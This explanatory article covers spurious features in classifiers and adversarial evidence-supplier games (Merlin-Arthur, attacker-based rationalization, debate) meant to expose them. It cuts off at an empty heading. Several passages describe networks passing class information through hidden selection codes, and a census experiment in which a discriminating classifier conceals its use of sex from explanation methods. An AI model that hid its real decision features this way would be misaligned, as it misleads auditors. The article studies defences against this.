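# Can an Adversarial Evidence Supplier Expose Spurious Features Before a Model Relies on Them?

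## Spurious features and how reliance on them is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into classes. Engineers train it by adjusting it until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. Any pattern that predicts the label helps it do this, even one unrelated to what the label means. A *spurious feature* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere. When it doesn't hold, a classifier that relies on the feature misclassifies inputs that people find easy.

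Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the standard example in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a neural network trained on them learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and fails on cows standing on a sandy beach. They informally call a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. That is a judgement about the task, which no statistic of the training set can settle. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this for medical images, where it takes domain expertise to determine that a hospital's tag on an X-ray has no bearing on the patient's age.

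A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Data can contain such a feature without a model learning to rely on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these images easily classified new ones that followed the same pattern. When the positions changed, it dropped to random guessing because it had learned location and ignored shape.

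Larger models have not eliminated the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* reached this conclusion in 2026 after evaluating 194 public models that link images with text.

### Cows and camels in numbers

A dataset might contain 1,000 photos of cows and 1,000 of camels. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but 1% of each class stands on the other background. A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature, so this dataset has four groups. One possible rule uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

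| Group | Photos | Answer of the background rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 990 | cow | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 10 | camel | 0% |
| Camels on sand | 990 | camel | 100% |
| Camels on grass | 10 | cow | 0% |

The rule is right on 1,980 of the 2,000 photos, or 99%, and wrong on the other 20. *Worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 0%.

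Testing a model on *clean data*, examples in which the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label, can reveal that it relies on the background. With 500 photos in each of the four groups, the background rule scores 50%, which is chance. Holding back some of the original photos as a test set does not reveal this reliance. Practitioners usually shuffle their data before splitting it, so the test photos have the same 99-to-1 skew and the rule scores about 99% on them too.

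Real networks can come very close to this caricature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built image datasets whose four groups made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the examples. In the simplest, called Squares, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature. A standard network trained on 800 images scored 97.5% on validation images with the same skew. On test images with equal groups, it scored 51.1%, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%. Worst-group accuracy is the right measure, but it is noisiest when the skew is strongest, because the small groups then have few validation images. Here the validation set held two images from each small group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

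The usual way of forming groups comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching the bird's habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. Stopping the training early lowered the average to 93.8% and the worst group's accuracy to 6.7%. Average accuracy alone would have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

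Worst-group accuracy is still indirect evidence of a shortcut, since a model can also do badly on a group because its examples are few or hard. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance more directly with a *spurious score*. They take inputs that lack the spurious feature and that the model does not assign to the associated class, insert the feature, and count how often the answer switches to that class. In the running example, this means putting grass under camels that the model had classified as camels. A model following the background rule would switch to "cow" every time, and one relying only on the animal's shape never would. Adebayo and colleagues treat a score above 0.85 as reliance and one below 0.1 as its absence. To run the test, the tester has to know which feature to insert.

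### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples (strictly, the lowest average loss, a smooth stand-in for error). If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model's error on it is $R_g$, the quantity to minimize is

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g R_g .$$

For the background rule this is $0.495 \cdot 0 + 0.005 \cdot 1 + 0.495 \cdot 0 + 0.005 \cdot 1 = 0.01$. Getting every photo in two groups wrong adds only one percentage point to the average error. Suppose shape is harder to read than colour, and a rule based on shape misclassifies 3% of the photos in every group. Its worst-group accuracy is 97%, compared with 0% for the background rule, but its average error is three times as high, so the background rule does better on average. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization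 Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as a feature that is easy to use and "barely hurts the loss".

The difference between the worst group's error and the average error is 99 points for the background rule and zero for the shape rule. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies this measure to language-model agents that choose between tools. In training, factual questions that required a web search came with a particular pair of tags, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When a mathematics question came with the same tags, the agent ran a web search.

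This arithmetic explains the shortcut only where the proper feature is harder to use or less reliable. If shape identified every animal perfectly, a shape rule would have zero error, and minimising average error would favour it. Networks take shortcuts even then. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reduced the cow and camel problem to four points, one per group, and found that a linear classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes ignores the background. They also trained the same kind of classifier on images of handwritten digits with an added two-valued "background colour". The digits alone determined the class, but the more strongly colour was correlated with class in training, the worse the classifier did on test data where that correlation was reversed.

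They trace the failure to a geometric effect and a statistical one. The geometric effect is that, with many examples to fit, a classifier can separate the majority with smaller weights if it relies on the background. The statistical effect comes from gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights, which makes the classifier rely on the background early and reduces that reliance very slowly.

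LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove something similar for a small nonlinear network. In their data, the true label depends on two coordinates jointly, and a third coordinate agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies this majority with a wide margin, learning slows and the true signal stays suppressed. As the number of coordinates grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority, where the third coordinate disagrees with the label. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share, like the 1% of the running example, the paper gives only preliminary evidence of a milder effect, in which the network seems to learn the true signal eventually without forgetting the spurious one.

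The twenty exceptional photos don't force the model to drop the shortcut either, because a large network can memorize them. The Waterbirds model with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on test images had 100% accuracy on the training images in every group, so by then the shortcut could not be detected from training error.

### Correlations in the data and correlations from selection

The link between cows and grass is a *dataset-borne correlation*, meaning that it is already present in the full training data, where anyone with the photos and their labels can measure it. Of the 1,000 photos that contain grass, 990 show cows. A feature's *precision* is the probability that another input containing it has the same class, so grass has a precision of 0.99 as evidence for "cow".

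A *selection-created correlation* is absent from the full data and arises only because someone chooses which part of each input to show. This can happen when one program selects a piece of the input and a second program classifies from that piece alone, a design meant to make the piece explain the answer. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with boats and islands. Suppose there are 100 photos of boats and 100 of islands, all containing both sea and sky. Sea and sky each have a precision of 0.5, so neither helps tell the classes apart. But if the selector shows only the sea from boat photos and only the sky from island photos, the classifier can learn "sea means boat, sky means island" and get all 200 right, because the selector's choice now encodes the class.

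Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, state the condition formally. A pattern $T$ is trivial if it is independent of the label $Y$ in the original data, so that $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$. The equality can fail under a particular selector $g$, because the classifier sees the pattern only when $g$ selects it. In an example they admit is cherry-picked, the selector selected only a full stop as evidence for a favourable beer review.

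The two kinds of correlation call for different checks. Counting labels against features in the full data reveals the link between grass and cows but no link between sea and boats. Changing the selector breaks the boat code but not the link between grass and cows, which never depended on a selector. An opponent could also use sea as false evidence of a boat in every island photo, but only 10 of the 1,000 camel photos contain any grass to use as false evidence of a cow.

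### Exposing a feature and removing reliance on it

An *evidence supplier*, or prover, is an agent that selects part of an input and passes only that part to the classifier. An adversarial supplier selects the part most likely to cause a wrong answer, without altering it. In the three-player game of Wäldchen and colleagues, Merlin is the helpful supplier, Morgana is the adversarial one, and Arthur is the classifier. Arthur is not told which supplier sent the evidence and may answer "don't know". If Arthur treats sea as proof of a boat, Morgana can send the sea from an island photo, and the resulting error shows that Arthur relies on a spurious feature.

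The two rival approaches do not use such an opponent. *Group robustness methods* try to improve a model's performance on the group it serves worst, usually by reweighting or rebalancing the examples. The best-known, group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. *Explanation-based regularization* penalizes a model when its explanation, such as a heatmap of influential pixels, points to features that someone has marked as irrelevant. Both approaches usually require labels in advance, either for each example's group or for the irrelevant parts of the input. An opponent might find the spurious feature without them.

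*Exposing* a spurious feature means letting someone see that the model uses it, while *removing reliance* on it means changing the model so that its answers no longer depend on it. A heatmap that highlights the grass exposes the feature but doesn't change the model. Reliance can also be removed without exposing the feature. Just Train Twice, a method Delzer and Bender describe, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On the cow and camel photos, the second model might well stop using the background even though nobody ever learned that the background was the problem.

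A model's reliance on spurious features is hard to detect. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions, and half were warned about possible spurious signals. No kind of explanation was effective in helping unwarned participants detect the reliance. Among warned participants, only one kind helped, and only with visible signals. Heatmap-style explanations could also point to a spurious signal that the model did not use. Delzer and Bender clustered heatmaps automatically to recover the groups, but on four of their nine datasets the results were too poor to use. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding spurious correlations in models that link images with text as an ongoing challenge, because nobody has a list of a model's biases beforehand.

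An adversary can serve either purpose, depending on how its findings are used. Liu and colleagues separate the two steps, which they call inspection and instruction. In inspection, an attacker searches a negative review for a fragment that the classifier will label positive, which can be just a full stop if the classifier has learned to rely on full stops. In instruction, they add a term to the classifier's training that pushes its prediction on the attacker's fragment towards an even split between the classes. Inspection alone would still find the full stop but leave the classifier relying on it.

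## The case for the adversary: a game with two evidence suppliers

Researchers first gave classifiers an evidence supplier to make their answers easier to check. If a classifier sees only a small piece of an input, a person can look at the same piece and judge whether it supports the answer. This check is useful only if the information is in the piece itself, not in the supplier's choice of it. An adversarial supplier is a way to enforce this condition.

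### From rationales to games

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on reviews from a beer-rating website. One network, the generator, picked a few words from each review, and the other predicted the reviewer's ratings from those words alone. The training data didn't mark which words to pick. Training penalized prediction error and long or scattered selections, which pushed the generator towards short phrases. On about 1,000 reviews that people had annotated sentence by sentence, 96% of the words it picked for the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance.

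But the two networks shared a goal and could reach it through a private code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) illustrates this with a generator that shows the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. The second network can then predict the class from the word's position alone, without receiving the words that indicate the class. The paper adds a third network that tries to predict the class from the words left over. The generator has to make this third network fail, so it can't leave out the informative words.

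*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the opponent the same job as the generator. For each class, one generator picks evidence for that class from texts that belong to it, and another picks evidence for the same class from texts that don't. A third network tries to identify which generator supplied each piece. If the first generator marks negative reviews with a comma, its opponent can take a comma from a positive review, and commas become useless as a signal. The paper proves that both generators do best by picking words typical of the class, but the proof assumes that, within a class, the words of a text occur independently of each other, which isn't true of ordinary language.

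*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for a different purpose, to let a weak judge supervise stronger AI systems. In its experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, a small network, could not see. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images when the debaters chose the six pixels. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. When the judge could name any digit, and every wrong one counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. The judge's weights stayed fixed during the debates,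 so the experiment doesn't show what a classifier learns from facing an opponent.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues did train the judge in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They borrowed the terms "complete" and "sound" from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power. A protocol is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Their prover argues for the same answer whether or not it is true. In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in an image. It could process only part of the image, and the prover sent it a location to look at. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover against it. The verifier still rejected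 almost every false claim, whereas a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted all of them.

### How Morgana breaks the code

The Merlin-Arthur classifier of Wäldchen and colleagues builds on these games. Unlike the judge in a debate, Arthur classifies each supplier's evidence separately. *Completeness* is how often Arthur gives the right class on Merlin's evidence. *Soundness* is how often Arthur avoids a wrong class on Morgana's evidence, by answering correctly or abstaining. Both are rates that anyone can measure on test data, like accuracy, whereas in proof theory a protocol either has these properties or lacks them.

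The boat code, in which Merlin sends sea for boats and sky for islands, shows why the game needs both suppliers. According to *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* (Turan, 2023), the presence of sea in the full photos carries no information about the class, but its presence in the pieces Merlin sends carries one bit, which is enough to determine the class. The game then goes through four stages.

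| Stage | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin and Arthur use the code, and Morgana attacks it | 100% | 0% |
| Arthur abstains on sea and sky | 0% | 100% |
| Merlin sends hulls and beaches, and Arthur learns to accept them | rises | stays high |
| Arthur accepts only evidence that occurs in one class | 100% | 100% |

At first Morgana wins every time by sending sea from the island photos and sky from the boat photos. A piece of sea is equally likely to come from Merlin with a boat photo or from Morgana with an island photo. Arthur can't tell these cases apart, so answering "boat" is wrong half the time. Answering "don't know" is safe against Morgana because abstaining counts towards soundness.

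Abstaining also makes the code useless to Merlin, because Arthur no longer answers when Merlin sends sea or sky. Merlin can improve only by sending something that Arthur can accept without risk, such as the hull of a boat. Morgana can't find a hull in a photo of an island, so Arthur can safely learn that hulls mean boats. The figures in the table are for perfect players and a clean dataset in which every boat photo shows a hull and no island photo does.

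*Interactive Classification 2*, a blog post on the method, gives the general argument that a feature uncorrelated with the class must also appear in inputs of the other class, where Morgana can select it. The argument holds only if the data includes those inputs.

Networks do invent such codes without an opponent. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur and Merlin without Morgana on five of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As they allowed Merlin fewer pixels, Arthur's error rate stayed low even though the selected pixels became less informative. The choice of pixels must therefore have conveyed the class. With Morgana included and soundness above 95%, their measure of this hidden communication fell to zero. Arthur's error rate on very small selections rose, as it should when the pixels contain too little information to identify the digit.

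### The three losses and the training loop

For an image $x$ with correct class $c(x)$, a supplier chooses a mask $s$ that keeps at most $k$ pixels. A fixed or random value replaces all the others, and Arthur receives the result, $s \cdot x$. Arthur returns a probability for each class and one for "don't know", which has the index 0. Merlin's loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability:

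$$L_M = -\log A(s \cdot x)_{c(x)} .$$

Morgana's loss counts "don't know" as an acceptable answer too:

$$L_{\widehat{M}} = -\log\big(A(s \cdot x)_0 + A(s \cdot x)_{c(x)}\big) .$$

Merlin looks for the mask that makes $L_M$ as small as possible, and Morgana for the mask that makes $L_{\widehat{M}}$ as large as possible. Arthur minimizes a weighted mixture of the two, averaged over the data:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_M + \gamma\,L_{\widehat{M}} .$$

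The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much Arthur gains from resisting Morgana compared with cooperating with Merlin. Its effect on the boat code is easy to calculate. Suppose Arthur gives "boat" the probability $p$ whenever it receives sea. Merlin sends sea from the boat photos and Morgana sends it from the equally numerous island photos, so the average loss on these pieces is

$$-(1-\gamma)\log p - \gamma \log(1-p),$$

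which is smallest at $p = 1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, Arthur still gives "boat" a probability of 75%, and the code survives. With $\gamma = 0.75$, that probability drops to 25%. The rest has to go to "don't know", because if Arthur gave it to "island", Morgana could start sending sea from the boat photos. Wäldchen and colleagues set $\gamma$ above 0.5 whenever they want good soundness.

Arthur first trains alone on whole images. Each later round makes two passes through the data. In the first pass, Merlin and Morgana both receive the whole image and its correct class and select their pixels, and the training program adjusts Arthur's weights to reduce the mixed loss. If the suppliers are neural networks, the program then adjusts their weights too. Each supplier can instead be a search procedure, which has no weights to train and searches for the best mask for each image separately. In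 the second pass, Arthur trains on whole images again.

### Two theorems

Low losses would be of little use if Merlin's evidence could still be uninformative, so Wäldchen and colleagues connect Arthur's error rates to the precision of that evidence. For Merlin as a whole they take the average over inputs $y$ of the precision of whatever Merlin selects from $y$:

$$\text{Pr}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,P_{x}[\,c(x)=c(y) \mid M(y) \subseteq x\,]\,\big] .$$

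Here $M(y) \subseteq x$ means that $x$ contains the feature that Merlin selected from $y$.

The first theorem assumes a perfect Morgana. Arthur *fails* on an input if Merlin's evidence doesn't lead to the right class or if Morgana's leads to the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let $\epsilon_M$ be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails when he uses his best strategy and Morgana uses her best reply to it. Then the data has a subset, containing at least a share $1-\epsilon_M$ of it, on which all of Merlin's features have a precision of 1.

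The proof starts by removing every input on which this best Arthur fails. If two of the remaining inputs, a boat photo and an island photo, both contained the feature that Merlin selects from the boat photo, Arthur would have to answer "boat" on that feature, since otherwise it would have failed on the boat photo. Morgana could then send the same feature from the island photo and get the answer "boat" there. Arthur would therefore have failed on the island photo, and that photo would already have been removed. So no such pair exists, and each of Merlin's features occurs in only one class within the remaining set.

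A perfect Morgana is realistic for small tables. The census data that Wäldchen and colleagues use have 14 columns, and there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them, so a computer can try them all. Such an exhaustive search is infeasible for images. The theorem also covers only a subset of the data, and the precision on the full data can be much lower. The reason is *asymmetric feature correlation*, written $\kappa$, a property of a dataset that lets individually uninformative features indicate the class when taken together.

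The second theorem covers the full data and allows all three players to make mistakes. It needs five numbers:

- $\epsilon_c$, the completeness error, is the share of inputs on which Merlin's evidence fails to produce the right class.
- $\epsilon_s$, the soundness error, is the share on which Morgana's evidence produces the wrong class. For both errors, the theorem uses whichever of the two classes is worse.
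- $B$, the class imbalance, is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.
- $\kappa$ is the asymmetric feature correlation.
- $\alpha$, the *relative success rate*, is how often Morgana finds a usable feature compared with Merlin, on inputs that contain one.

Write $r = \kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha$ for the soundness error adjusted for the last two quantities. The guarantee is then

$$\text{Pr}(M) \ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B} ,$$

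and a large $\kappa$ or a small $\alpha$ weakens it by making $r$ larger.

If each error is 0.1 and $\kappa$, $\alpha$ and $B$ all equal 1, then $r$ is 0.1, the fraction is $0.1/(0.9+0.1) = 0.1$, and the precision is at least $1-0.1-0.1 = 0.8$.

The boats and islands example shows where the two subtractions come from. Merlin's evidence convinces Arthur on at least 90 of every 100 boats, and Morgana convinces him that an island is a boat on at most 10 of every 100 islands. Since Morgana is as good as Merlin at finding a usable feature, for every nine boats that contain one of Merlin's successful boat features, at most one island does. With $\kappa$ at 1, this ratio holds for the average single feature as well as for the whole set. So, on average, at most one in ten of the photos that contain such a feature is an island, which gives one subtraction of 0.1. The other comes from the photos on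 which Merlin fails, where the proof sets the precision of the evidence to zero, the worst case.

Precision translates into mutual information, which measures in bits how much the presence of a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is one bit. At a precision of 0.8, the remaining uncertainty is at most

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$$

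bits, so Merlin's features carry at least about 0.28 bits on average. That is a modest guarantee for an Arthur that is right on 90% of Merlin's evidence and resists Morgana 90% of the time. It is also only an average. Wäldchen and colleagues show how to get from the average to individual features, and with these numbers their result ensures only that at least 60% of Merlin's selections have a precision of 0.5 or more, which is no better than a coin toss. With errors of 0.01, the guaranteed average rises to 0.98, and at least 80% of the selections have a precision of 0.9 or more. The theorem becomes useful when both errors are small.

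Anyone with a test set can estimate the two errors and the class imbalance, but Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Neural Concept Verifier* that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ cannot in general be estimated from data. They use the theory to motivate their method, not as something to measure in their experiments. Nobody can directly measure the precision of a large feature in natural images, because the exact feature will hardly ever occur twice. The theorem replaces this unknown with two error rates that are easy to measure, but it also requires two assumptions that are hard to check.

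### Hiding a feature in census data

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether the game can stop someone from concealing what a classifier uses. They trained Arthur on the UCI Census Income dataset, a table of personal data about adults, to accept men and reject women, as a discriminating employer might. Merlin could send only one column of the table. To encourage concealment, they added a penalty $\beta$ to Merlin's loss for sending the column "sex". They also removed the columns "relationship" and "marital status" because these correlate strongly with sex.

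| Weight on soundness ($\gamma$) | Penalty for showing "sex" ($\beta$) | Merlin's evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sex | Arthur discriminates openly |
| 0 | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminates and the reason stays hidden |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | sex | Arthur discriminates openly, despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | columns other than sex | Accuracy falls to 0.45 |

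The second row is another example of the boat code. Everyone in the table has an education level and a number of working hours, so the choice between the two columns can convey a person's sex whatever the entries are. Someone inspecting the evidence would think Arthur was deciding on education and working hours. Morgana can exploit the code by showing women's education and men's working hours. The code stops working once Arthur has to resist her with soundness of at least 90%. Merlin then either shows "sex" and incurs the penalty, or hides it and leaves Arthur with an accuracy of 0.45, which is close to chance. If he hides it, the discrimination stops too.

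The same manipulation worked on common explanation methods that have no adversary. Wäldchen and colleagues tested six methods that score how relevant each column is. For each method, they trained an ordinary network to predict sex while keeping the "sex" column inconspicuous in the explanation. Every network reached over 98% accuracy, and none of the explanations strongly highlighted "sex". A network without access to the column reached only 75%, so the manipulated networks must have used it.

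This is good evidence that an adversary can break a selection-created correlation, though on a small problem in which Merlin sent a single column. It is weaker evidence about the cows and camels, because the experimenters knew from the start which feature to look for and weren't trying to find an unknown spurious one. Wäldchen and colleagues envision using the method for auditing. A regulator could require a hiring classifier to reach high completeness and soundness, and an auditor would attack it with their own Morgana, which would have to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin. If the classifier still met the requirements, the auditor could inspect Merlin's evidence for protected attributes such as race or sex.

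### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

Comparing the guarantee with practice requires data simple enough to measure precision directly. Wäldchen and colleagues used pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. For each feature that Merlin selected, they searched the collection for other images with the same pixel values in the same places and counted how many belonged to the same class. In one of their examples, a feature selected from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them fours. A feature selected from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them twos.

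They ran the comparison with search procedures in both roles, with neural networks in both roles, and with a network as Merlin against a search procedure as Morgana. Averaged over ten training runs, the measured precision was above the calculated bound in every case. They take this as evidence for their assumption that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ stay moderate, but say the assumption needs more extensive testing on other datasets.

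The bound was tight for large masks, but for very small ones it fell far below the measured precision, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. Since the theorem uses the worse class, this makes the guarantee nearly useless even when Merlin's features are good. The bound was also too low when the two suppliers were of different kinds. The network playing Merlin had to learn from the training images which pixels to select, while the search procedure playing Morgana could optimize directly on each test image.

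Two-digit problems are much simpler than photographs. Turan and colleagues say the original game is hard to scale because the suppliers have to search through individual pixels and people find the resulting masks hard to interpret. Their version first uses a pretrained model to turn the image into a list of concepts, from which Merlin and Morgana select. They report that this helps reduce shortcuts, although they didn't design it for that purpose.

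### Spurious features that are already in the data

When a correlation comes from the dataset, like the one between grass and cows, Morgana has few photos to exploit. Suppose Merlin sends only the background and Arthur follows the background rule. Merlin's evidence leads to the right answer on 990 of the 1,000 photos in each class, so completeness is 99%. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the 10 camels on grass and the 10 cows on sand, so soundness is also 99%. With $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ again at 1, the second theorem guarantees an average precision of at least 0.98, and counting the photos gives a true value of 0.9802. The theorem correctly certifies the background as informative, even though it is a shortcut, because grass is excellent evidence for "cow" in this dataset.

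The training loss also does little to discourage it. Merlin sends Arthur grass for 990 cow photos, while Morgana sends it for only 10 camel photos. At $\gamma = 0.75$, the weight that cut the probability of "boat" on sea to 25%, Arthur still minimizes the loss by giving "cow" a probability of 97% when he sees grass.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a separate result for biased samples like this one. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that the dataset comes from and $\mathcal{T}$ the true one. For a feature $z$, they define the misrepresentation $d_z$ as the difference between the probability of the class given $z$ under $\mathcal{D}$ and under $\mathcal{T}$. If grass indicates cows 99% of the time in the dataset but only 50% of the time in the world, its misrepresentation is 0.49. With high probability, when both error rates are low, the true precision of a feature that Merlin selects is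 at least

$$1-\delta-d_z ,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. So a feature that passes between Merlin and Arthur is either informative in the world or misrepresented in the data. Their example is the water in photographs of boats in PASCAL VOC, a well-known image collection, where it predicts "boat" far better than it should.

The result doesn't show which of the two is the case. Calculating $d_z$ would require the true distribution, and anyone who had that wouldn't need the game. Instead, a person has to look at what Merlin sends and notice that it shows grass and no cow. So when a correlation comes from the dataset, the helpful supplier can expose it. The adversary helps indirectly by stopping Merlin from using a code, so that the person sees evidence Arthur really relies on.

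Inspecting Merlin's evidence can still miss a shortcut. If Arthur accepts both grass and the shape of a cow, Merlin may send the shape every time, and an inspector would see only cow shapes. The only sign of the shortcut would be Morgana's successes on the few camels that stand on grass. If no camels stood on grass, there would be no sign at all.

Wäldchen and colleagues concede that although the adversary prevents spurious correlations that arise from the selection, others may remain in the original data. In their census experiment, for example, they put "relationship" and "marital status" back into the table and kept the high penalty on "sex". Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.71 with soundness still required. Merlin mostly sent "relationship", and Morgana could do little about it because that column indicates a person's sex. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether using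 such a feature amounts to discrimination.

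## The adversary at work on text: review rationales and retrieved documents

Researchers can check what the adversary finds in handwritten digits or a 14-column table because the inputs are small. Text is harder to check because even a short review allows an enormous number of selections, and nobody can list its features beforehand. Liu and colleagues added an attacker to the training of networks that classify beer and hotel reviews from a few selected words. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) used Merlin and Morgana to train language models that answer questions from documents. Both teams' results mostly concern correlations created by the selection itself, and whether an answer depends on the evidence at all. Neither team tested whether the adversary would find a known correlation planted in the dataset, like the one between grass and cows.

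### How a full stop comes to predict a good review

Liu and colleagues start from the design of Lei and colleagues, in which a generator selects words from a review and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. Nearly every beer review contains a full stop, so in the full data a full stop carries no information about the label. Suppose there are 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable reviews, and early in training the generator happens to select a full stop from 60 of the favourable ones and 40 of the unfavourable ones. When the predictor receives a full stop, the review is now favourable 60% of the time, and the predictor learns this weak association. Training rewards the generator when the predictor is right, so the generator selects full stops from favourable reviews more often, and the association grows.

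The predictor learns from $P(Y \mid Z, g)$, where $Y$ is the label, $Z$ the selected piece and $g$ the generator. Earlier work had treated this as $P(Y \mid Z)$. These distributions can differ because training adjusts the generator's weights using both the selected pattern and the label, which makes the generator a common effect of both. Independent quantities can become dependent once a common effect is fixed. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if a bell rings only when they match, anyone who hears the bell and sees one coin knows the other.

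To show that this happens in practice, Liu and colleagues ran a diagnostic on beer reviews labelled for aroma. They removed accuracy from the generator's objective, so the generator selected about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. When they gave the same snippets to the full-text predictor, it got only about 58% right. They conclude that the snippets contain little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to use trivial patterns.

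The diagnostic shows that high training accuracy doesn't guarantee informative selections, but it doesn't show that the generator's choices encoded the label. Nothing in this test rewarded the generator for encoding it. The 95% is accuracy on the training reviews, and the predictor did not generalize well to held-out ones. Snippets are about 14 words long, so a network could reach 95% by memorizing them, even if the selections followed no consistent code. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the snippets contain, because the full-text predictor had not been trained on isolated fragments.

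### The attacker's objective and the predictor's

The attacker is a third network that also selects words from the review. For each review $X$ with label $Y$, the training program draws a wrong class $Y_A$ at random, and the attacker learns to select words that make the predictor choose it:

$$\min_{\theta_a} H_c\big(Y_A,\; f_p(f_a(X))\big) .$$

Here $f_a$ is the attacker, $f_p$ the predictor, $\theta_a$ the attacker's weights, and $H_c$ the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the target class a low probability. The generator $f_g$ and the predictor train on a different objective:

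$$\min_{\theta_g,\theta_p} H_c\big(Y,\; f_p(f_g(X))\big) \;+\; \min_{\theta_p} H_c\big([\tfrac{1}{n},\dots,\tfrac{1}{n}],\; f_p(f_a(X))\big) .$$

The left-hand term is the usual accuracy term. The right-hand term is the instruction, and its even split over the $n$ classes serves the same purpose as Arthur's "don't know". Training alternates between the two objectives. The attacker has to select about as much text as the generator, which makes their selections harder to tell apart, but it may select words scattered across the review because trivial patterns are often scattered.

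Liu and colleagues show that an attacker of unlimited capacity can always exploit a trivial pattern that the predictor relies on. If the predictor relies instead on a phrase that occurs only in good reviews, the attacker has nothing to select.

Real reviews are often mixed, though, and an unfavourable one may contain sincere praise. The attacker could select that praise, and the instruction would then teach the predictor to ignore good evidence. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this would go. Let $P_1$ be the share of favourable reviews that contain praise and $P_2$ the share of unfavourable ones. If the generator selects the praise in favourable reviews and the attacker selects it in unfavourable ones, the predictor's loss is lowest when it gives "favourable" the probability

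$$f = 1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)} .$$

This is at least 0.75 whenever praise is at least as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones, so the predictor still treats praise as a sign of a favourable review.

But the formula also applies to words that aren't real evidence. If every review contains a full stop, $P_1$ and $P_2$ both equal 1, and the predictor settles at 75% for a full stop too. The instruction alone therefore doesn't eliminate the code. It does reward the generator less for using the code than for finding words that occur in only one class, for which $f$ can approach 1. The instruction does almost nothing against a correlation that comes from the dataset. Grass appears in 99% of the cow photos and 1% of the camel photos, which gives $f = 1 - 0.01/2 = 0.995$.

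### Overlap with human annotators

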